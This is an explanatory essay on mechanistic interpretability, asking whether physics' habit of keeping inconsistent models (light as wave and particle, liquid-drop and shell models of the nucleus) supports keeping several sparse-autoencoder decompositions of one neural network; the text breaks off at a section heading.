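# Inconsistent scientific models as a precedent for keeping several decompositions of a neural network

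## Why one network can be decomposed in several ways

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Engineers design this procedure, but they don't write the computation it produces and can't understand it just by inspecting the parameters. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reconstruct that computation, and they often start with a decomposition, which breaks the network's internal activity into simpler parts.

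Different methods decompose the same network into different parts. Some researchers take this as a sign that the methods aren't good enough yet. Others defend pluralism about decompositions, the view that one may keep several decompositions of a network without any of them being the single correct one. One argument for pluralism is an analogy with physics. Physicists have long kept models of the atomic nucleus that contradict each other, and they can freely choose coordinates and gauge (choosing a gauge means choosing among descriptions of the same physical situation).

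### Activation vectors and their coordinates

Most of the debate concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, and for each position in the text, it computes a list of numbers, the activation vector. The most studied of these vectors belong to the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer roughly as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

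h' = h_old + Attention(h_old)

h_new = h' + MLP(h')

The attention part carries information between positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position on its own. Both only add to the stream, so the vector at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. The architecture therefore already provides one decomposition, a sum with one term per component. This sum shows what each component added, but not what the additions represent. To find that out, researchers look for parts that match features, which are properties that a network is said to represent, such as "this text is in French".

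The obvious candidates are the individual numbers in the list. These numbers are coordinates in one of many possible bases, the one whose axes are the network's neurons. A basis is a set of directions, as many as the space has dimensions, in which every vector has exactly one set of coordinates. For example, the vector (3, 1) lies three steps along the first axis of a plane and one step along the second. If the axes are turned by 45°, the same vector has the coordinates (2.83, −1.41).

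Early researchers hoped that each neuron would represent one feature, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. This may simply mean that the features don't line up with the neuron axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features that lie along two perpendicular neuron axes. After a 45° rotation, each neuron responds to both features, but the features are as separate as before, and rotating back recovers them perfectly. The neuron axes matter more in some parts of the network than in others. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes those axes special, whereas Barez and colleagues note that no operation in the residual stream singles out its axes.

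The other possible reason is more troublesome, because no rotation removes it. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions. Shi and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Let two features each be either absent (0) or present (1), and store both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If h is 1, the first feature is present, and if h is −1, the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because h is then 0, the same as when neither is. If each feature occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, both occur together in one out of ten thousand. A network whose features are rare can thus represent more of them than it has dimensions, with few errors.

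Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, and polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because they can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. But if it holds, no basis can include all of a network's features, because there are more features than basis directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual response is to give up on bases and learn a larger set of directions from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active members of such a set. Given an activation vector x with n numbers, it computes a code z with m numbers, and from the code a reconstruction x':

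z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x' = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices and b_enc and b_dec are vectors, all of which the SAE learns. The function f keeps the entries of the code from going below zero and sets most of them to exactly zero. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L(x) = ‖x − x'‖² + λ S(z)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that are not sparse; in the standard version, S(z) is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The experimenter chooses λ, which sets the weight of the penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active parts but a worse reconstruction. Designers usually fix the length of every learned direction at one. Otherwise an SAE could shrink all its coefficients and lengthen its directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest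 entries, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

The columns of W_dec are the learned directions, which together form the SAE's dictionary. A latent is one of these directions together with its coefficient in z, which measures how active it is. Researchers typically interpret a latent by collecting the texts on which it is active and looking for what they have in common. They disagree about whether a latent that can be interpreted this way corresponds to a feature of the network.

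Transcoders and crosscoders are related to SAEs. An SAE reconstructs a single vector, while a transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. A crosscoder learns one sparse code and uses it to reconstruct the activation vectors of several layers, or of two models, at once.

### What an oversized dictionary costs

A dictionary can have many more directions than the space it describes has dimensions. The residual stream of the language model GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and the largest has 98,304 latents, each with its own direction. With so many directions, the same vector can be written as a combination of them in more than one way.

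Shi and colleagues give an example in a plane, with three directions of length one at 120° to each other. The three add up to zero, so adding the same amount of each to any combination leaves the result unchanged. The codes (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (5, 4, 4), which list the amount of each direction, therefore all give the same vector. In general, when m directions share n dimensions and m is greater than n, there are at least m − n independent ways to change the code without changing the reconstruction. For the largest dictionary of GPT-2 Small, there are at least 97,536.

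An SAE returns one code for each vector because its encoder is a fixed function. In the plane, a preference for sparsity favours (1, 0, 0), which has one active direction instead of three. Classical results on dictionary learning show that sparsity also favours a single code in larger cases if the directions overlap little. When they overlap heavily, different sparse combinations from the same dictionary can produce the same vector, and Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models.

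The dictionary can also be chosen in more than one way. Lewis Smith, in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), imagines a network that represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine entries, one for each coloured shape, needs only one. Both reconstruct every input perfectly, but the nine-entry dictionary incurs a lower sparsity penalty, even though the network by stipulation uses the six. In the extreme case, Smith notes, an SAE with enough latents could devote one to every data point, which would be maximally sparse but explain nothing.

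The parts that an SAE finds depend on the network, the size of the dictionary and the strength of the sparsity penalty. They also depend to some extent on chance, since training runs with different random starting points (seeds) produce different dictionaries.

### The search for true features

Some researchers treat the existence of several decompositions as a technical obstacle to finding a canonical set of units, which Leask and colleagues describe as unique, complete, and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They attribute to earlier work the conjecture that a large enough SAE would find such a set, the network's "true features", but their own results count against it. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers either to look for them by other methods or to choose the dictionary size that suits the task.

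One proposed strategy for AI safety is to list all of a network's features and check whether each is safe. Smith notes that this makes sense only if a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely, an assumption he calls the strong feature hypothesis. He accepts that many directions represent simple properties of the input, but doubts that everything in a network works this way. A network might, for example, keep something like a program's loop counter, which has a clear role in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input. It is also unclear whether "dog" is one feature or a bundle of features for different breeds.

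Suppose a network has true features, so that its activation vectors are sparse combinations of the directions in some fixed dictionary, plus noise. An SAE then succeeds if it recovers that dictionary, up to the order and scale of its entries. The dictionary is identifiable if the evidence is sufficient to recover it this well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical standards in the field, treats identifiability as the precondition for any realist claim, meaning a claim to have found the particular algorithm that a network implements. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evidence generally leaves a class of explanations that it cannot distinguish, and that finding a set of latents interpretable does not show that the set is unique. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) likewise describes SAE latents, taken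 as mechanisms, as underdetermined.

There could still be one right dictionary that nobody can yet identify, even though present evidence does not single one out. Barez and colleagues report work that trains a language model further together with its SAE, keeping the dictionary's directions perpendicular so that each activation vector has a unique code. Because this training changes the network, it shows that one can build a model with a privileged decomposition, but not whether the original model had one.

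### Pluralism about decompositions

Pluralists make a stronger claim than that the evidence is thin. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that a complex system must have one natural decomposition independent of what anyone wants to explain. In its example from biology, one physiologist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple event, while another breaks it down into the opening and closing of ion channels. Both describe mechanisms, neither description is more real than the other, and which one matters depends on the question. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support "causal understanding, prediction, and intervention" rather than by how faithfully they mirror a network's "real" structure. Detecting deception may call for a different decomposition than controlling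 a model's outputs does.

Decompositions can fail this standard, and how many do depends on how strictly researchers apply it. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random initial values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. If such scores were enough to justify keeping a decomposition, pluralists would have to accept nearly any decomposition. The standard's intervention requirement is harder to meet by accident, provided that researchers check how intervening on a latent changes the model's behaviour and compare this with the effect of intervening on random directions.

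The biological examples also give no reason to accept rival accounts at a single level, because they involve accounts at different levels. Ion channels are parts of neurons, and an account of the channels fits together with an account of how the neuron fires. Two dictionaries for the same layer of a network are not obviously related in this way, since they describe the same vectors at the same level and divide them up differently.

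### The argument from precedent

Physics seems to offer what biology's levels do not: rival accounts of one system, which scientists keep side by side with a good conscience. The argument from that precedent runs:

1. Science keeps inconsistent models of one system, and is right to do so.
2. The decompositions of a neural network are like those models in the respects that make it right to keep them.
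3. So it is right to keep several decompositions of a neural network.

The first premise contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. It claims that the models are inconsistent, not just simplified for different purposes or written in different notation, and that scientists are right to keep them. Physicists might keep two conflicting models only because they lack a better one, in which case the precedent would favour patience and further work on true features.

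Whether the second premise holds depends on why physicists are right to keep two models. If the reason is that each model can be translated into the other without loss, the same must be true of network decompositions. Rotated axes for the residual stream meet this condition, since rotating back restores every number. SAE dictionaries don't necessarily meet it, because each only approximates the activation vectors and two of them may leave out different things. If the reason is instead that each model predicts what the other cannot, someone has to show that each dictionary similarly captures something the other misses. So the premise could easily hold for one kind of decomposition and fail for another.

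## What makes two models of one system inconsistent

Models can conflict in several ways, only some of them serious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* calls two models inconsistent if they represent the same system (their target) but ascribe incompatible properties to it.

Some apparent contradictions disappear when we state the conditions under which each claim holds. The encyclopedia reports an example from the philosopher Anjan Chakravartty, in which salt dissolves in water and yet sometimes stays solid in it. Both claims are true, because salt always has the disposition to dissolve but does so only if the water is unsaturated and at a suitable temperature. Chakravartty thinks many seemingly inconsistent models ascribe dispositions of this kind.

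The remaining cases fall into four relations, ordered here from the mildest to the most serious:

1. Redescription: each model translates into the other without loss, and both make the same claims.
2. Limit: the models contradict each other, but one reproduces all the successful predictions of the other under some limiting condition, such as low speed.
3. Conflict in idealizations: the models make contradictory simplifying assumptions, but their successes don't depend on the contradiction.
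4. Strict incompatibility: the models contradict each other in assumptions that they need in order to derive their successful predictions.

A pair that fits more than one of these descriptions belongs under the mildest.

### Redescriptions and limits

The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Readings of 20°C and 68°F are consistent because F = 1.8C + 32 converts either number into the other. Coordinates in the original and rotated axes of the residual stream can also be converted into each other, so they are consistent too.

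Newtonian mechanics and special relativity really do contradict each other. According to Newton, two observers in relative motion measure the same time between two events, and according to Einstein they generally don't. But the two theories make nearly the same predictions for slow objects. In relativity, a body with mass m and speed v has the kinetic energy

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

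and c is the speed of light. For small v, this expands to

E = ½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² + …

The first term is Newton's formula. At the speed of an airliner, about 250 metres per second, the second term is roughly half a trillionth of the first. At half the speed of light, Newton's formula gives a value 19% too low.

The philosopher Florian Boge defines a theory T₁ as the limit of a theory T₂ if every successful empirical prediction of T₁ also follows from T₂ under some mathematical limiting procedure. The definition allows different procedures for different predictions. It covers only successful predictions, so relativity doesn't have to reproduce Newton's incorrect ones.

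Theories without equations can be related in a similar way. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Modern chemistry has no such substance, but it can recover the older theory's successes by replacing the release of phlogiston with the donation of electrons. Boge calls a family of theories in one field a success-continuum if, for any two of its members, one recaptures all the empirical successes of the other. Phlogiston theory and its successor form such a family, as do Newton's mechanics and Einstein's.

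### Conflicts between idealizations

Lisciandra and Korbmacher (2021), in *Multiple models, one explanation*, distinguish a model's substantial assumptions, which describe the target's core causal mechanism, from its auxiliary assumptions, which simplify the situation or make the mathematics manageable. Two models that conflict only in their auxiliary assumptions can still describe the same mechanism. Lisciandra and Korbmacher call models conceptually inconsistent when their substantial assumptions conflict.

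Suppose one model of a pendulum includes air resistance but treats the cord as weightless, while another includes the cord's weight but leaves out the air. These models contradict each other about both the air and the cord. Neither is a limit of the other, because only the first can predict how the swings die down and only the second can predict how the cord's weight affects their timing. But the first model's prediction can be accurate even if the cord has weight, as long as that weight has little effect on how fast the swings die down.

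One can often find out whether a prediction depends on an idealization by changing the idealization. Frigg, in *Models and Theories*, describes a study of this kind by the philosophers Weisberg and Reisman. They started from a standard model of predators and prey, in which the prey population V changes at the rate

rV − aVP

where P is the number of predators, r is the birth rate of the prey and a measures how much prey the predators kill. Without predators, the prey would multiply forever. Weisberg and Reisman therefore also studied a version with a maximum population K that the environment can support:

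rV(1 − V/K) − aVP

The original model predicts that both populations will oscillate forever without the swings shrinking, but the second version doesn't. Both versions do predict that a poison that kills both species will increase the prey relative to the predators. Weisberg and Reisman obtained the same result from a third model, which tracks individual animals instead of population totals, provided that the species coexist. In all three models, more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on unlimited growth or on treating populations as totals, though it doesn't prove that real animals behave as predicted.

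Models of turbulent fluids are a less obvious case. The philosopher Margaret Morrison discusses several that look incompatible but, as Frigg reports, represent different parts or aspects of a flow that physicists can model separately. Frigg compares them to the maps in an atlas, which together give a fuller picture than any one alone.

Aerodynamics provides a simple example, though not one of Morrison's. Lecture slides from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, list several ways to treat the boundary layer, the thin layer of air that a wing's surface slows down. With a "slip" condition, the air slides freely along the surface, and the calculation neglects the boundary layer. With a "no slip" condition, the air at the surface is at rest relative to the wing, and the calculation resolves the whole layer, using 40 to 80 grid points. The two conditions contradict each other about the air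 at the surface, and in ordinary flight the no-slip condition is the accurate one. Engineers can still use the slip condition to calculate the flow further out, where friction matters little. They don't use it to calculate the friction on the wing, so its successes don't depend on its false assumption about the surface.

But some models of turbulence do give rival answers to the same question. When a heavy fluid lies on top of a lighter one, the two mix turbulently, and the equations for this flow have many solutions, not all of them physically relevant. Glimm, Cheng and colleagues, in *A crisis for the verification and validation of turbulence simulations*, describe three algorithms that each use a different physical principle to select the relevant solution. Scientists dispute which principle is correct. This looks like an ordinary scientific disagreement that further work might settle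 in favour of one side, so it's a poor precedent for pluralism, which needs cases where scientists knowingly keep conflicting models. Lisciandra and Korbmacher argue that such cases also exist, and that disagreement among scientists can't explain them.

### Essential posits

Newtonian mechanics and phlogiston theory contradict their successors on basic points, yet the successors can explain why the older theories worked. Boge accounts for this by distinguishing two ways a posit (an assumption of a theory) can matter.

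A posit is fundamental to a theory if and only if removing it makes the theory conceptually incoherent. The existence of phlogiston is fundamental to phlogiston theory, since a material can't release a substance that doesn't exist.

A posit is essential relative to a success-continuum if and only if it plays a non-trivial part in deriving successful predictions and is the weakest posit (the one that claims least) in any theory of the continuum that does so. The existence of phlogiston isn't essential, because a theory without it still yields the successful predictions.

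Two theories from the same field are strictly incompatible if and only if they contradict each other on essential posits. Boge calls all other pairs at least weakly compatible.

Boge also offers a practical test for mathematical theories. One may judge two theories strictly incompatible if they make contradictory claims and neither is the limit of the other. This test can give the wrong answer when the theories conflict only in their idealizations. The two pendulum models would count as strictly incompatible, although neither needs the assumption that the other contradicts. He presents the test as a criterion, not a definition, so the definition should decide such cases.

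### Seven planets or nine

In response to a referee's objection, Boge illustrates strict incompatibility with an imaginary dispute in astronomy. Two sets of theories make successful predictions, one on the assumption that the solar system has seven planets and the other on the assumption that it has nine. The referee suggested that both assumptions could be approximately true if there were really eight.

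Boge agrees that a theory with eight planets would unify the field if it recovered the successes of both sides. But suppose that assuming eight planets always ruins the predictions. One could still save them by assuming "seven or nine" planets, but this would leave the number open. Boge argues that there would then be no good reason to think that both theories are approximately true, even though seven and nine are close.

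He describes two ways this could happen. In the first, there are 20 planets, eleven of them completely dark and one detectable only under special circumstances. If their gravitational effects cancelled out in the right way, a theory that left out the eleven dark planets could make some correct predictions, and a theory that left out two more could make others. These theories, with nine and seven planets, would both succeed despite being far from the truth. In the second, there are exactly seven planets, and physical effects occasionally create the illusion of one or two more.

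The example also shows that a disagreement about a single number can be serious. Lisciandra and Korbmacher call models factually inconsistent if they share essentially the same assumptions but use different initial conditions or parameter values. Two theories with the same laws but different numbers of planets would be factually inconsistent. If each theory needs its own number to make its successful predictions, the two are strictly incompatible, even though factual inconsistency sounds milder than a conflict over the causal mechanism.

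The planet example shows only that strict incompatibility is possible. Boge's main real example is the atomic nucleus, where two successful kinds of model make opposite assumptions about the mean free path, the average distance a particle travels between collisions.

### Light as a wave and as particles

The wave and quantum models of light were once considered a candidate for strict incompatibility. When light passes through two narrow slits, it produces bright and dark bands on a screen, as waves do when they reinforce and cancel each other. But when light knocks electrons out of a metal, the electrons' maximum energy depends on the light's frequency, not its brightness. Einstein explained this by assuming that light delivers its energy in separate portions, or quanta, each with energy E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is Planck's constant.

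Einstein and the physicist Leopold Infeld wrote in 1938 that "we have two contradictory pictures of reality". They thought that neither picture could fully explain light by itself, but that the two together could. Lisciandra and Korbmacher, who quote the passage, add that this was true at least relative to the physics of the time.

Quantum theory removed the need to choose between the pictures. Paul Dirac had already begun to apply it to light in 1927, and other physicists developed a full theory, quantum electrodynamics, by the end of the 1940s. In the experiment with two slits, the theory assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each of the two routes to a point on the screen. The probability of detecting light at that point is

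P = |A₁ + A₂|²

The amplitudes can reinforce or cancel each other, which produces the bands. Each detection still absorbs a whole quantum of energy, so very dim light leaves single dots on the screen. The bands appear only as the dots accumulate. For bright laser light, the quantum theory's predictions approach those of the classical wave theory, so the classical theory is a limit of the quantum theory in this case.

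In Boge's terms, the essential posits turned out to be weaker than the two pictures. Explaining the bands requires amplitudes that add, but doesn't require energy to be spread continuously along a wave. Explaining the experiment with the metal requires light to give up its energy in whole quanta, but doesn't require each quantum to follow a definite path. These weaker posits are compatible. Light is a weak precedent for keeping contradictory models permanently, because physicists found a single theory that explained the successes of both models.

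### Which posits are essential?

This history suggests an objection to the classification. If physicists could be wrong about what they needed to assume about light, they could be wrong in other cases too. Boge discusses a similar problem with an example from the philosopher Peter Vickers. Niels Bohr derived the spectrum of ionised helium by assuming that electrons can follow only certain orbits. But the same spectral lines follow from the weaker assumption that the atom has discrete energy levels. Even this is stronger than necessary, because real spectral lines have some width, so the energies only need to cluster around discrete values. Vickers points out that a still weaker assumption might be enough.

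Boge concedes that nobody has a general account of what makes a posit absolutely essential, and that there may not be one, but he replies that his argument doesn't need one. His definition compares only the theories available at a given time, so a posit stops being essential if a later theory derives the same predictions from something weaker. He adds that scientific realists, who hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, can't weaken their posits indefinitely. Eventually the posits might only summarise relations between observations, leaving realists nothing to believe about what lies behind those observations.

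The reply succeeds, but it makes every judgment of strict incompatibility provisional. Someone who suspects that a conflict is superficial can try to show this by finding weaker posits that preserve both models' successes. Until someone finds them, their mere possibility is no reason to treat the conflict as resolved.

### Which conflicts need a defence

Using both Celsius and Fahrenheit needs no philosophical argument, because the two scales never conflict. Using Newtonian mechanics alongside relativity requires only an estimate of the error at the speeds in question. Using an idealized model requires showing that the idealization makes little difference to the result, which is a scientific task.

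None of this helps with strictly incompatible models. Together they imply a contradiction, so a scientist can't accept everything that both imply. Lisciandra and Korbmacher ask how mutually inconsistent models can together provide coherent information about their target. A common answer is to reserve each model for its own purpose or context, so that the models fit together like the tiles of a mosaic. This fails when scientists use several inconsistent models to account for the same aspect of a system, as they do with ensembles of climate models.

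Frisch (2014), in *Models and scientific representations*, argues that inconsistent assumptions aren't an insurmountable obstacle once we consider the user's role in constructing and applying a model. Even if this makes such models usable, the user still needs a reason to rely on one assumption for one question and on its opposite for another.

Pluralists who cite strictly incompatible models as a precedent have to show that each decomposition of a network captures something the others miss. They also have to show that each decomposition's successes depend on the assumptions that make it incompatible with the others.

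## The liquid-drop and shell models of the nucleus

The atomic nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, both called nucleons, which attract each other strongly at short distances. Quantum mechanics provides an equation for this system, but nobody can solve it exactly for more than a few nucleons. Kamal (2014), in the textbook chapter *Nuclear Models*, gives this as the reason physicists invented nuclear models. Each model makes its own simplifying assumptions and explains only some of the experimental facts. Kamal lists 13 facts that need explaining, including the nearly constant density of nuclei, their spins and the fission of uranium.

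The liquid-drop model and the shell model are the best-known models of the nucleus. In *Models of the Nucleus*, the philosopher William Penn writes that the drop model explains fission and scattering experiments, while the shell model explains nuclear decay and the excitation of single nucleons. But *Shell model*, a set of course notes from the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering, says the drop model also helps explain alpha decay, in which a nucleus ejects two protons and two neutrons together.

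### The mass formula

The liquid-drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of incompressible fluid. Large and small drops of water have the same density, and evaporating a gram from either takes nearly the same energy. Similarly, all but the lightest nuclei have about the same density, and their binding energy (the energy needed to pull all the nucleons apart) is roughly proportional to the number of nucleons. Both facts make sense if each nucleon attracts only its near neighbours, as molecules in a liquid do.

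In 1935 the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker turned this picture into a formula for the binding energy B. For a nucleus with Z protons, N neutrons and A = Z + N nucleons, it is

B = a_V A − a_S A^(2/3) − a_C Z²/A^(1/3) − a_A (N − Z)²/A + δ

The volume term, a_V A, is the binding energy the nucleons would have if each were completely surrounded by others. Nucleons at the surface have fewer neighbours, so the formula subtracts a surface term. Because the density is constant, the radius of the drop is proportional to A^(1/3) and its surface area to A^(2/3).

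The Coulomb term accounts for the electric repulsion between protons. This repulsion has a long range, so every proton repels every other, and the energy is roughly proportional to Z² divided by the radius. Some versions, including the one in *Advanced statistical methods to fit nuclear models* (2018), use Z(Z − 1) instead of Z², because a proton doesn't repel itself.

The asymmetry term lowers the binding energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons differ. It comes from the Pauli exclusion principle of quantum mechanics, under which no two nucleons of the same kind can occupy the same state. Protons and neutrons therefore fill two separate sets of energy levels from the bottom up. Replacing protons with neutrons in a balanced nucleus forces the new neutrons into higher levels than the protons occupied.

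Finally, nucleons of the same kind tend to form pairs. The pairing term δ is positive if Z and N are both even, negative if both are odd, and zero if A is odd.

The formula is "semi-empirical" because theory supplies the form of the terms but physicists fit the coefficients to measured masses. In *Least-squares fitting applied to nuclear mass formulas*, Mohammed-Azizi and Mouloudj (2021) fitted four coefficients to 2,452 nuclei and fixed the size of the pairing term at 12/√A, with energies in MeV (millions of electronvolts).

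Lead-208 has 82 protons and 126 neutrons. With the fitted coefficients, the five terms are:

| Term | Formula | Value for lead-208 (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 15.5461 A | +3,233.6 |
| Surface | −16.9598 A^(2/3) | −595.4 |
| Coulomb | −0.7036 Z²/A^(1/3) | −798.5 |
| Asymmetry | −23.0253 (N − Z)²/A | −214.3 |
| Pairing | +12/√A | +0.8 |
| Total | | 1,626.2 |

The measured binding energy is about 1,636 MeV, so the formula is wrong by only 0.6%. It also correctly predicts that lead is the most tightly bound nucleus with 208 nucleons. More protons would increase the Coulomb term, while fewer would increase the asymmetry term. The binding energy is greatest where the two effects balance, which for A = 208 is at Z = 82.0.

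But the formula's 10 MeV error for lead-208 is more than three times its typical (root mean square) error, which Mohammed-Azizi and Mouloudj report as 3.06 MeV. Measurement error can't explain it, because physicists know the masses of most nuclei far more precisely than this.

### How a drop splits

The surface and Coulomb terms also explain why heavy nuclei can release energy by splitting. Suppose a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, becoming uranium-236, and then splits into two equal halves. The volume and asymmetry terms stay the same in total, and the pairing term changes by only one or two MeV. Two small drops have more surface than one large drop, which raises the surface energy by 168 MeV. But the two groups of protons end up far apart, which reduces the Coulomb energy by 357 MeV. The difference of about 190 MeV is released, mostly as kinetic energy of the two fragments. Real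 fragments usually differ in size, but the energy released is similar.

This raises the question of why uranium doesn't split at once. A drop must stretch before it splits, and at first stretching costs energy. If the ends of a spherical drop move outwards by a small fraction α of its radius while its volume stays the same, then

- the surface energy increases by the fraction 2α²/5, and
- the Coulomb energy decreases by the fraction α²/5.

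For uranium-236, the surface energy is 648 MeV and the Coulomb energy is 964 MeV. A small deformation therefore raises the surface energy by 259α² MeV and lowers the Coulomb energy by only 193α² MeV, so the nucleus resists it. The nucleus would stop resisting only if its Coulomb energy were more than twice its surface energy. With these coefficients, that requires Z²/A to exceed 48, and uranium-236 has a Z²/A of 36.

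In *Nuclear Models* (1969), a survey for physicists, David Inglis describes what happens at larger deformations. The drop develops a neck, and once the neck is narrow enough, the electric repulsion outweighs the surface tension and the drop breaks. As the deformation increases, the energy therefore rises to a maximum, the fission barrier, and then falls. An incoming neutron can give the nucleus enough energy to go over the barrier. A nucleus can also fission spontaneously by quantum tunneling through the barrier.

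### Nucleons in a shared well

According to the FAMU-FSU notes, the drop model can't explain properties of individual nuclei such as their stability, spins and magnetic moments. Physicists also noticed that nuclei are unusually stable if they have a "magic number" of protons or of neutrons (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126). Atoms show a similar pattern. The noble gases are unreactive because their electrons exactly fill a group of energy levels, called a shell. Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen developed a shell model for the nucleus around 1949.

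In the shell model, each nucleon moves almost independently through the average attraction of all the others. Unlike an atom, which has a heavy centre that attracts the electrons, a nucleus has no central attracting body. A nucleon deep inside the nucleus has neighbours on every side, and their pulls nearly cancel. The net pull is strong only near the surface, where it points inwards. The average potential therefore resembles a well with a flat bottom and steep sides.

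Inglis starts from a simpler well with the shape of a parabola, in which the energy levels are evenly spaced, like the rungs of a ladder. From the bottom up, the rungs have room for 2, 6, 12, 20, 30 and 42 nucleons of one kind. Filling them in order gives the running totals

2, 8, 20, 40, 70, 112

Only the first three are magic numbers. A more realistic well with a flatter bottom shifts the levels within each rung but doesn't produce the right numbers either.

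The missing interaction is spin-orbit coupling, which links a nucleon's spin to its motion around the nucleus. In the units of quantum mechanics, the orbital angular momentum l is a whole number and the spin is ½. They can add up to a total angular momentum j of either l + ½ or l − ½. In nuclei, the state with the larger j has the lower energy, and the difference grows with l. The level with the largest j on a high rung therefore drops furthest, far enough to join the levels below.

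A level with total angular momentum j holds 2j + 1 nucleons of one kind. Beginning with the fourth rung, the levels that drop have j = 7/2, 9/2, 11/2 and 13/2, so they hold 8, 10, 12 and 14 nucleons. Adding these to the running totals gives the remaining magic numbers:

20 + 8 = 28

40 + 10 = 50

70 + 12 = 82

112 + 14 = 126

Physicists chose the strength of the spin-orbit coupling partly to obtain these numbers, so the agreement alone would be modest evidence for the model. Nuclear spins provide a further test. The angular momenta of the nucleons in a filled shell cancel, so a nucleus with one nucleon beyond a filled shell, and an even number of the other kind of nucleon, should have the angular momentum of that single nucleon. Oxygen-17 has one neutron beyond the magic number 8, in a level with j = 5/2, and neodymium-143 has one beyond 82, in a level with j = 7/2. Their measured spins match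 these values. The rule also works when a shell is missing one nucleon. Lead-207 has one neutron fewer than 126, the gap is in a level with j = ½, and the measured spin is ½.

Inglis reports that the shell model works remarkably well close to the magic numbers. Further away it has to be modified, because many nuclei there are elongated like a rugby ball, and calculations that start from a spherical well usually predict too little distortion. The physicist Sven Gösta Nilsson therefore started from an elongated well and filled its levels with nucleons.

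Lead-208 is doubly magic because its 82 protons and 126 neutrons both fill their shells. This helps explain why the drop formula underestimates its binding energy. Apart from the small pairing term, the formula varies smoothly with the numbers of protons and neutrons, so it can't include extra binding that appears only near magic numbers. The 10 MeV shortfall only approximates this extra binding, because the formula's coefficients come from a fit to magic and ordinary nuclei together, and a different fit would leave a somewhat different shortfall.

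### Two mean free paths

The shell model's success is surprising if one thinks of the nucleus as tightly packed with strongly interacting particles. In 1973, Baranger wrote in *The present status of the nuclear shell model* that theorists were still wondering why the model works. The difficulty concerns the mean free path between collisions.

A nucleon can have an orbit with a definite energy only if it goes around several times before another nucleon disturbs it. Otherwise the energy levels become so broad that they overlap, as the physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf explain in a passage Boge quotes. The mean free path must therefore be several times the width of the nucleus, which for lead-208 is about 14 femtometres (a femtometre is a millionth of a nanometre).

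The drop model, by contrast, requires nucleons to move together. It goes back to Niels Bohr's idea that a particle entering a nucleus quickly shares its energy with all the nucleons. In a textbook, Kamal infers from this that the particle's mean free path must be much shorter than the width of the nucleus, and that nucleons can't move independently. Collective oscillations, in which the whole drop repeatedly changes shape, also require the nucleons to move like a fluid.

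A rough calculation shows why a mean free path of medium length would not preserve both models' successes, even approximately. In quantum mechanics, if a collision disturbs a state after an average time τ, the state's energy is uncertain by about ħ/τ, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The fastest nucleons in a heavy nucleus move at somewhat more than a quarter of the speed of light, so a mean free path of λ femtometres gives an uncertainty of about 55/λ MeV. The shell model's energy levels for lead-208 are about 7 MeV apart before spin-orbit coupling, which makes many of the gaps smaller.

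| Mean free path (femtometres) | Uncertainty in energy (MeV) | Effect on a nucleus 14 femtometres wide |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | Shells stay distinct, but a nucleon can cross the nucleus several times without a collision |
| 5 | 11 | Shells merge, but a nucleon still collides only two or three times per crossing |
| 1 | 55 | Shells disappear, and collisions are frequent enough for a fluid |

A compromise between the two models, with a mean free path of 5 femtometres, reproduces the successes of neither. The uncertainty in a nucleon's energy is larger than the spacing between energy levels, so the magic numbers disappear. The nucleon also collides only two or three times as it crosses the nucleus, which is too few to spread its energy quickly among the 207 others, as the liquid-drop model requires.

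Boge (2018), in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, concludes that physicists need contradictory assumptions to derive the two models' predictions, which would make the models strictly incompatible. The calculation above, however, assumes that one mean free path applies to every nucleon in every situation. Bohr was thinking of a particle that enters the nucleus with excess energy, whereas the shell model describes nucleons in their lowest available orbits. This difference is a starting point for arguing that the models are compatible.

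### Not quantum against classical

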